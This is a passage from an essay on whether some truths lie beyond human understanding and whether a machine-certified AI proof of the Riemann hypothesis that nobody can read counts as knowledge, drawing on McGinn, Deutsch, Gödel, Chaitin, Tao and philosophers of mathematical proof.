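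Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Scientists in the 17th century thought they understood a motion only if they could explain it by objects pushing on each other, like the parts of a clock. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton himself called absurd. Chomsky argues that nobody solved this problem, and that scientists settled for understanding their theories instead of the world. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) replies that Einstein did. In general relativity, matter bends space and time around it, and the effect spreads outwards at the speed of light, so nothing acts at a distance.

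Chomsky could answer that curved spacetime is nothing like clockwork either. But physicists can explain and use it, so they seem to have given up one narrow idea of what understanding requires, rather than understanding itself. They also waited more than two centuries for the concept, which shows that people can lack a concept for a long time and still be able to form it.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

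The best-known argument that a particular truth is beyond human understanding is in the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for instance, are presumably closed to the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist.

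McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what its senses have shown it. It could watch a kettle boil and wonder why, but it could never think of a molecule, so boiling would puzzle it forever even though the explanation is ordinary. He thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces conscious experience.

McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and asks how people could find it. By looking inward, people learn what pain feels like but nothing about how the feeling depends on the brain. When they examine a brain, they find things with a size, shape and position, and he thinks nothing of that sort could make the link understandable. Scientists often infer things they can't see, such as atoms, but he argues that they introduce only the concepts they need to explain what they observe, and that physical concepts are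 enough to explain everything they observe in a brain.

According to McGinn, greater intelligence would not help as long as people kept forming their concepts in these ways. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor contrasts not being smart enough with being "smart in the wrong way", and suspects that these may amount to the same thing. However, more memory or speed might help someone who isn't smart enough, while someone who is smart in the wrong way would need a different kind of mind.

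The step about inference looks weakest. Researchers who study consciousness observe brains, but they also ask people what they are experiencing and compare the answers with the brain activity, so they might need a new concept to explain both together. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a different objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. An answer might always feel baffling to people even if they could state it and work with it. Quantum mechanics is already a bit like this.

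Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking people can't find the explanation of consciousness conflict with his claim that a natural one exists. If nothing resembling the properties that science studies could explain consciousness, it is hard to see what would make the explanation natural. McGinn admits that centuries of failure are only suggestive evidence that people can't find it. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, regards the whole thesis as an intuition that fits badly with the history of ideas.

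Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument gives us no reason to expect the same limit in mathematics. He remarks that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. Students learn to do calculations in spaces with infinitely many dimensions, for example, though nobody has seen one. McGinn even suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without perception or introspection might be able to explain consciousness.

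### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects the idea that there is a limit to what people can understand. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if another intelligence only thinks faster or remembers more, people can make up the difference with paper and computers. He says that believing it could understand things that no extra speed or memory would let us understand amounts to believing in the supernatural, because anything, including Zeus, could lie beyond such a barrier.

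Deutsch claims that no barrier prevents people from understanding things better, not that they can understand anything completely. When the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) told him in an interview that he could never understand how the prime numbers are distributed, Deutsch replied that this was the wrong standard, because nobody fully understands anything.

The comparison with the supernatural is not convincing. Rats cannot understand prime numbers, but prime numbers are not supernatural, and McGinn insists that the explanation of consciousness is as ordinary as that of how the liver makes bile. Deutsch is more convincing when he points out that someone could say "people can never understand this" about any unsolved problem. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't mean that people will succeed.

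Deutsch has a better reply to the comparison with animals: they don't understand anything at all. He told Cowen about Richard Byrne's observations of wild gorillas, which learn a complicated series of hand movements for getting at a food that is hard to open. If an injury disables a gorilla's thumb, one of the movements becomes useless, but the gorilla still makes it every time. Deutsch concludes that it never knew what the movement was for. If he is right about animals, we know of no mind that can explain some things but can never explain others, and Chomsky's rat is a poor model for us.

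In his interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel objected that a cat can work out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch attributed this to very sophisticated inherited programs. But even if animals explain nothing, humans are then the only species known to explain things, and we can't tell from one species whether the ability to explain is all or nothing.

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, John Horgan argues that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. They didn't evolve to do number theory either, yet some are very good at it, so we can't infer an ability's limits from what it first evolved to do.

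Chomsky replies to Deutsch that progress can be endless without being unlimited. He points out that there are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them are Greek. One problem with this example is that an English speaker can read a Greek book in translation. His other example, which avoids this problem, is that someone could list whole numbers forever without reaching the square root of 2.

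### Is simulating an idea the same as understanding it?

Deutsch relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that a single machine, with enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other machine can. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same. If an AI's thinking is a computation, a person could in principle go through all of it by hand.

A grandmaster could do AlphaZero's arithmetic on paper. After many lifetimes of multiplying and adding, they would arrive at the same surprising bishop move, but might still not know why it was good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. One participant in the online discussion about Deutsch says they could have learned the rules for manipulating symbols in logic when they were in kindergarten,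 but would not have known what the rules were for or been able to work them out again after forgetting them.

A defender of Deutsch could say that the person, the paper and the rules understand the idea together. Perhaps they do, but then the person only does the calculations. If we ask the person to explain the bishop move or adapt the plan to another position, they can only start calculating again.

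Deutsch agrees that calculating is not understanding. In *Opening Paragraphs*, he imagines memorizing a formula that gives the position of every planet at any time. The formula would be more useful than a table of past positions, but someone could use it to predict where the planets will be without understanding why they go there. So he also needs to claim that anyone who can create explanations at all could eventually create any explanation.

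Deutsch defended part of this claim to Patel. If some creature had a special part of its brain that let it grasp a concept we can't, he argued, that part would only receive and send signals and chemicals, so engineers could build a device that did the same and connect it to a human brain. But Deutsch also guesses that someone could give an ape a human mind by making intricate changes to its neurons, and that wouldn't mean apes can understand quantum theory. His argument is about what a brain could do after enough rewiring. He might be right about that and still be wrong about what people can learn with the brains they have, which is the question Chomsky and McGinn are asking.

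### Theorems whose proofs are enormously long

Deutsch told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible has to give an argument. Logicians have such arguments about the length of proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, so we can measure its length by counting its symbols.

Some short theorems have only very long proofs. Suppose we had a formula for the maximum length needed to prove any theorem of n symbols. A program could then check whether a statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no program can do this for every statement in a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. So whatever formula we choose, even 2^(2^n), some theorems need longer proofs.

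Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in the same year, shows that a stronger system can make some of these proofs enormously shorter. A later, more general version applies to any consistent system S that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If S can't prove a statement A, adding A to S as an axiom makes a stronger system. Then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a theorem of S whose shortest proof has k symbols in the stronger system but more than f(k) symbols in S.

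The reason takes only a few steps:

1. For any statement B, the stronger system has a short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom.
2. Suppose that proofs in S were never longer than f allows. Then whenever S could prove "A or B", it would have a proof below a length that we could calculate in advance.
3. A program could try every text up to that length, and so find out whether S can prove "A or B".
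4. S can prove "A or B" exactly when B follows from S together with "not A". The program could therefore tell us everything that follows from S and "not A". But this is also a consistent system that includes arithmetic, so Church and Turing's result rules out any such program.

Gödel's methods also give a more concrete example, the statement "This statement has no proof in S with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If S had such a proof, the statement would be false, and S could prove it false by checking that proof. S would then contradict itself, so if S is consistent, the statement is true. S can also prove the statement by checking every text with fewer than 10^100 symbols, but that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Anyone who accepts that S is consistent can use the short proof above instead.

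The logician Harvey Friedman found examples that don't refer to themselves. One is about sequences of trees, which are diagrams that branch out from a single point. The first tree may have up to 11 points, the second up to 12, and so on. The theorem is that in any long enough sequence, one of the trees fits inside a later one, if we allow its branches to stretch. The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this, but the number of symbols in the shortest such proof is larger than the number given by a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). Axioms that allow reasoning about infinite sets give a short proof, which mathematicians understand.

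So a theorem whose proof is too long to follow in one system may be easy to understand in another that has an extra axiom. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the new axiom, because an AI could shorten any long proof by adding an axiom that contradicts the others, which would make every statement provable, including false ones.

None of this shows that any particular theorem from an AI system has only long proofs. Showing that would require ruling out every short proof, which logicians have done mostly for statements they chose for the purpose. The Riemann proof became about 150 times shorter in five days, without any new axioms.

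### Facts with no simpler explanation

In the 1960s Gregory Chaitin, Andrei Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff independently proposed measuring the information in a list by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but for most lists, no program is much shorter than the list itself. There are 2^1000 lists of a thousand zeros and ones, but fewer than 2^990 programs with under 990 binary digits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these lists can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the list.

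Chaitin found a number, Ω (omega), whose digits are just as hard to compress. Ω is the chance that a computer program eventually stops if each of the program's binary digits is chosen by a coin toss. Ω has a definite value, so each of its own binary digits is either 0 or 1. But Chaitin proved that axioms with N binary digits of information can settle at most N digits of Ω, plus a fixed number that doesn't depend on the axioms. To settle another thousand digits, mathematicians would need about a thousand more binary digits of axioms, so they might as well assume those digits of Ω as axioms.

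Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, describes a similar limit on predictions, which he calls computational irreducibility. Some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. He studied rows of black and white cells in which every cell changes colour according to a simple rule. Two of these rules show the difference:

- **Rule 90.** A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, we can work out how many there will be after a million steps without running the rule. Written in binary, a million contains seven 1s, so the answer is 2^7, or 128.
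- **Rule 30.** A cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or there was at least one black cell among itself and its right neighbour, but not both. The pattern looks random, and Wolfram thinks that behaviour like this generally has no shortcut.

Even an irreducible process has features that are easy to predict, and Wolfram says that science mostly studies these. For example, the outermost cell on each side of the rule 30 pattern is always black. Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one such system, and the network predicted the simple parts well but the complicated parts only roughly. The network was tiny by today's standards, so this result is weak evidence about what current AI can do.

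Wolfram's general principle is a hypothesis, but computer scientists have proved something similar for particular problems. For instance, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in n².

These limits apply to machines as much as to people. An AI can run rule 30 much faster than a person with a pencil, but if there is no shortcut, it understands the result no better than the person does. It also can't derive the digits of Ω from simpler axioms. The exact limit of 7,825 in the Pythagorean triples problem might be a mild example of a fact with no short explanation, though nobody has shown that it is. Most theorems that mathematicians care about are unlike arbitrary digits, and mathematicians usually chose to study them because they hoped there was a reason they were true.

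### Which limits could people move?

A lack of interest is the easiest obstacle to change. Deutsch's example is his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Hall could learn it if his life depended on it, as some of Deutsch's relatives learned new languages when they had to emigrate. Similarly, a university could pay two specialists to spend a year on an AI proof that nobody has read.

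Memory is a harder limit to overcome, because people can keep only a few separate things in mind at once. They can write the rest down, but someone who has to look up every step may never see how the steps fit together. Teaching can help by combining many things into one. The digits 149162536496481 are hard to remember until someone points out that they are the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9. A good lemma similarly lets a reader treat many steps of a proof as one. When nobody can find a good lemma, an implant that enlarged working memory might help, but no existing implant does this for mathematics.

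A career is also too short to learn everything. If it takes five years to master a field, someone who works for 40 years can master eight. By Zador's count, the Riemann proof drew on 12. If better courses cut the time to three years, the same person could master 13. People also may not need to know all of a field to follow one proof, and longer lives would help too. A team can already cover all 12 fields, but each member might understand only part of the proof.

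Deutsch thinks almost anyone could learn quantum computing if they grew up in the right culture and wanted to. Patel doubts it, because identical twins who grow up in different families tend to have very similar IQ scores, which suggests some differences in ability are inherited. But if even a few people can understand a theorem, they can look for easier ways to explain it to everyone else.

If people really can't form a concept, better teaching or a longer life won't help. With paper and computers they could use the concept, as the grandmaster could use AlphaZero's arithmetic, but they wouldn't understand it. For that they would need a different kind of mind, perhaps one with the extra brain parts that Deutsch imagines. The participant who recalled kindergarten thinks that gradual improvements to their brain might let them understand anything, but that they still couldn't explain it to the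 person they are now. People without the improvements would then have to treat that person much as they treat an AI now, by checking the answers they can check and deciding whether to trust the rest.

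## Is a certified result that nobody understands knowledge?

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof on 21 November 2026, mathematicians had excellent grounds to believe the theorem, but nobody could say why it was true. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask what mathematicians gained from the certification. They could publicly explain why they accepted the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument worked, which of its ideas mattered and where else those ideas might lead.

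People who disagree about such results are often answering different questions, such as whether anyone knows that the theorem is true, whether anyone knows why it is true, or how valuable the result is. Someone can consistently answer "yes" to the first, "no" to the second and "very" to the third.

### Did the four colour theorem rest on an experiment?

Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken had used an experiment to fill a gap in their proof of the four colour theorem, because only a computer had checked the cases. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote his complaint that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, "nor has any seen a proof that it has a proof".

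Tymoczko's argument starts from a program's report that every case passed. To conclude that every case really passes, people have to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results. They learn this from experience with computers, just as they learn from experience that thermometers work. Tymoczko concluded that people do know the theorem, but that their knowledge is empirical. Philosophers had usually thought of mathematical knowledge as *a priori*, meaning that it rests on reasoning alone.

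Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs would then be empirical too. A mathematician who relies on a long hand calculation assumes that whoever did it made no slips, and that assumption also rests on experience. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, recalls that people worried about errors in the code for the four colour proof, but that nobody seemed bothered about some ten thousand cases checked by hand, many by Appel's 13-year-old daughter.

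The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998. Suppose a mathematician halfway through a proof uses a lemma she remembers proving yesterday, without first testing her memory. Burge thinks she is entitled to trust her memory unless she has a reason not to, and that her knowledge is still a priori because it rests on the reasoning she remembers. He thinks the same is true when a computer does the reasoning for her.

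Duede and Davey agree in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, provided that people understand what the program is doing at each stage. Appel and Haken could in principle have said which map their program was testing and how. Nobody can say this about a neural network. If a network had learned to recognize maps that need only four colours and had never made a mistake in tests, its output would be strong evidence but would not give a priori knowledge.

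However, a network can also write a formal proof for a checker whose workings people understand. Duede and Davey argue that people then gain a priori knowledge of the theorem, even if nobody can read the proof or explain how the network found it. The Riemann proof fits this description.

But Burge's default trust ends when people have a reason for doubt, and by November they had one, because several soundness bugs had turned up in Lean's kernel that summer. They regained confidence partly through the proof that con-leche is consistent, but also by fixing the bugs and running several kernels on different machines. Some of that is ordinary evidence about software, as Tymoczko would have expected. Detlefsen and Luker were also right that mathematicians had always needed evidence of this kind, since they know from experience how often referees miss mistakes. *Mathematical methods and human thought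 in the age of AI* (2026) argues that earlier technology had moved mathematicians' standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, where people accept both theory and well-designed experiments.

Whichever side is right, people know that the four colour theorem is true. Even if that knowledge is empirical, so is most of what anyone knows.

### Is trusting a kernel like taking an expert's word?

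The number theorist's friend relies on an expert's testimony to believe that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares. According to De Toffoli and Duede, a proof is special because it gives people a reason that does not depend on testimony, since they can in principle check it without trusting anyone. Nobody could check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by reading them, so accepting the proof may look like relying on a machine's testimony.

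Unlike an expert, a kernel has no reputation to protect, follows public rules, and can be run again by someone who distrusts everyone involved. But a good expert may notice that a theorem's statement does not match what its author meant, which a kernel cannot do.

Mathematicians use several kernels for much the same reason that they consult several experts. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians will not use a theorem in their own proofs until several experts say they have checked it. Each additional expert makes a serious error less likely, because people with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways. Additional checkers help less when they share a blind spot, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did with one of the August bugs.

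Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis did not run a kernel themselves and rely on reports from Sutherland, Rubinstein and the others who did. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have not read Andrew Wiles's proof either, so they were relying on testimony long before an AI formalized it. The difference is that the testimony for Fermat's Last Theorem comes from people who understood an argument, while the testimony for the Riemann hypothesis comes from people who ran a program.

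Tanswell and Berg think that reliability alone cannot turn evidence into mathematical justification. They point to tests that can show a number is prime with an extremely small chance of error. An error may be less likely than in a typical published proof, but mathematicians still do not call the test a proof. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's explanation is that a proof should allow an expert to become convinced just by considering its steps. Someone who reads the record of a primality test also has to trust that whoever ran it chose the numbers used in the test at random.

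By this standard, a long formal proof is a borderline case, because it contains everything needed to establish the theorem but no expert could consider every step. Tanswell and Berg, however, are not entirely convinced that the cases in the proof of the four colour theorem are beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

They also doubt that proof checkers solve the problem, for two reasons. The first is that a language model may change an argument's meaning when translating it into formal language. That does not apply to the Riemann proof, because people had written the formal statement years earlier and Claude's proof was already in Lean. The second is that someone can tamper with a machine, whereas it is hard to imagine tampering as a reason to doubt Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Kumar's false proof of July shows that this worry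 is realistic. But Euclid's proof takes a few lines, so a fairer comparison is with the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups, where unnoticed human error is a serious worry.

### Does a proof have to explain anything?

Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time verifies that the total is 5,050. *The Wandering Must Continue* contrasts this with writing the numbers forwards and then backwards underneath, so that each of the hundred columns adds to 101. The two rows total 10,100, so each row totals 5,050. Someone who has seen this knows why the total is right and can find the sum of the numbers up to 1,000 almost at once.

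William Thurston, a Fields Medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians mainly want this second kind of result. He thought the controversy over the four colour theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" (quoted by Weatherall and Wolfson) and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He also thought that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that competing for credit for theorems slowed progress.

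De Toffoli and Duede go further and make understanding part of the definition of a proof. They argue that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which mathematicians could then share and build on. They say people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. By this definition, the AI "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis does not qualify.

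People could still have been right to believe the theorem. Duede and Davey argued that people can know a theorem from a formal proof they can't read. De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, challenges the idea that justification in mathematics always requires a genuine proof. She points out that careful mathematicians sometimes accept arguments that later turn out to be wrong, and thinks it may be too strict to call their beliefs unjustified. So someone could accept both views and hold that on 21 November people knew the Riemann hypothesis was true but did not yet have a proof of it.

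The definition awkwardly makes a proof's status depend on who has read it and when. The theorem would have gained a proof about a week after its certification, when Liu wrote the argument out. The classification of finite simple groups would be a doubtful case because no one has fully understood it, though people wrote all of it. Writing a proof in ordinary language is also not enough to make it understandable. Alpöge later admitted that the 250,000 pages he had claimed for his written version were a joke, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for most people to read.

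The summary above De Toffoli and Duede's article also says that none of the AI proofs have given people insight. That is too strong, since experts understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture within weeks.

The mathematician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad defends a version of the Standard View, in which formal correctness ultimately justifies belief in a theorem. On this view, mathematicians who judge an ordinary argument correct are in effect judging that a formal proof exists. Someone who already has a formal proof that several kernels accept could hardly have better grounds for belief.

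Another event on 20 November supports him. The mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found that 293 of its statements were false as printed. The whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. For anyone who wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, Alpöge's correct but unreadable proof was more useful than Masullo's failed one, even though Masullo's was in ordinary mathematical language.

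Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof can be correct and still lack epistemic value, their term for what proofs do for mathematicians. A computer could correctly prove a million equations between long numbers without teaching anyone anything. For a proof to have epistemic value, the theorem has to be interesting, and the proof should show why it is true.

They also argue that correctness is not necessary, because a faulty argument can contain a valuable idea. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem had a fatal gap, but Percy Heawood used its method to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on the same method. No single formal system can decide which proofs are valuable either. Logicians highly value Gerhard Gentzen's 1930s proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, though it uses a principle that cannot be proved from those axioms.

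These arguments are convincing about value, but they don't conflict with Avigad's claim about belief. Kempe's work was valuable even though it wasn't a good reason to believe the theorem.

Whether people know *why* the Riemann hypothesis is true depends partly on what understanding means, and philosophers disagree about that. According to one recent proposal mentioned in a Boston Review essay, people understand a proof when they can reconstruct the plan behind it. According to another, they understand it when they can reason successfully with it. On either account, nobody understood the whole proof on 21 November. By early December specialists could explain the plan and had adapted the method, though with a lot of help from AI.

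### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

One of the hundreds of theorems that had depended on the Riemann hypothesis is about testing whether a large number is prime. To test a number n, programs often raise smaller numbers, called bases, to high powers and check the remainders after dividing by n. A number that is not prime can pass with some bases, so the usual test chooses bases at random and leaves a tiny chance of error. Building on work by Gary Miller, Eric Bach showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd n that is not prime fails for at least one base no larger than 2(ln n)².

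For a 600-digit number, that limit is about 3.8 million. A program that tries every base up to the limit therefore gives an answer that is certain, provided the program and computer work correctly. The program is the same as it was before November, but people no longer have to assume an unproved hypothesis. They don't need to know anything about theta lifts to use it. (Mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime, so the practical gain is modest.)

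They do need to understand the statement of the theorem. The decimal for 1/7 repeats the six digits 142857, and for a prime p, the repeating block of 1/p has at most p − 1 digits. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that infinitely many primes reach this maximum, provided the Riemann hypothesis also holds for the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. Mathematicians often call that assumption the generalized Riemann hypothesis too. Alpöge's theorem is about Dirichlet L-functions, so it does not settle Hooley's question, though someone who only matched the names could think it did.

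*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes how a mathematician feels personally responsible for understanding the proof of any theorem they cite. It suggests that formal statements, which make every assumption explicit, could let people use theorems as reliable building blocks without understanding their proofs.

Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that merely knowing a theorem is true can help people prove others. This is a large concession in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof would establish hundreds of theorems that now depend on assuming it. Even a proof nobody could understand would do this, which counts against their claim that such a proof does not contribute to what mathematicians are trying to do.

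Still, a certificate is much less useful to someone who wants to prove a similar theorem. When Liu and Axiom extended the result to larger number systems, they needed the idea of estimating a determinant of theta lifts in two ways, which they could not have learned from being told that the hypothesis was true. Understanding also matters for people outside mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports Tao's view that engineers and physicists won't search through the latest research papers, so a result has to reach textbooks before they can easily use it.

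### Rewarding digestion

In August, before the Riemann proof, Tao proposed giving less prestige to whoever proves a theorem first and more to the people who check, explain and teach it. While working on a hard problem, people used to develop new techniques, train students in them and write textbooks, so a first proof was a reasonable sign of this other work. An AI can now produce the proof without that work. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

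Tao divides problem solving into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory that students learn. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. He also suggests that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. Calling it incomplete seems more useful than refusing to call it a proof, because it accepts that the theorem is established and still leaves credit for the people who explain it.

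Alpöge could not have given such a talk on 20 November. If he had withheld the code until he could, Sernau, Rubinstein and Liu would have had nothing to work on, and the explanations might have taken much longer to appear. So Tao's rule works better for deciding what journals should accept than for deciding what people should release. Tao lists a registry of formal proofs among the new projects that could help mathematicians, and certified results could wait in such a registry until somebody can explain them.

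*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) objects that machines can take over digestion too. Tao posted an explanation of a new counterexample on his blog, apparently to show what mathematicians could still contribute, but disclosed that an AI had generated the thoughts in it. AI also drafted much of the early explanation of the Riemann proof. If universities reward written explanations instead of proofs, people may have AI generate them.

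A paper used to be evidence that its author understood the subject. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one by a person and one by an AI. The mathematics is the same, but readers can no longer infer from the text that whoever submitted it understands the mathematics. A talk with questions from experts would be better evidence, as long as the speaker has to answer without an AI. Tao's rule could therefore still work if universities judged people on what they can explain in person.

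Even a good AI explanation may be a poor way to learn. Tao warns that a text can be so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. In a paper by a person, readers can often tell where to slow down from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. When Tao was young, he filled a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

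Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compare credit for theorems to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, which turns other metals into gold. McBurnett quotes their conclusion that once gold is no longer scarce, "eventually it can no longer serve as currency". Etingof and Gerovitch hope teaching and explanation will earn recognition instead.

That depends on somebody paying for the work. *The Wandering Must Continue*, by the mathematician Jun-Yong Park, warns that administrators may conclude that people no longer need to understand proofs if machines can produce and verify them. In 2023, West Virginia University voted to close its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to reduce a deficit. AI was not the reason, since AI systems were not yet proving famous theorems, but the decision shows how vulnerable such programmes already were. Park estimates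 that training a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years, so a university that reversed such a decision could not quickly replace the people it had lost.

Park proposes "comprehension residencies", in which institutes would pay mathematicians to study major machine proofs, simplify them and extract their ideas. The residents would have to produce an explanation instead of a new theorem. If each manuscript took two months, 24 full-time residents could study all of OpenAI's October release in about five years. But AI companies could release thousands more manuscripts in that time, so somebody would have to choose which ones were worth studying.

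Even a funder who cared only about correct theorems would need some people who understand mathematics. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that an AI can easily produce a subtly wrong argument that takes years of training to diagnose. Lean can catch the mistake if the argument is formalized, but only someone who knows the subject can check that the formal statement means what it should.
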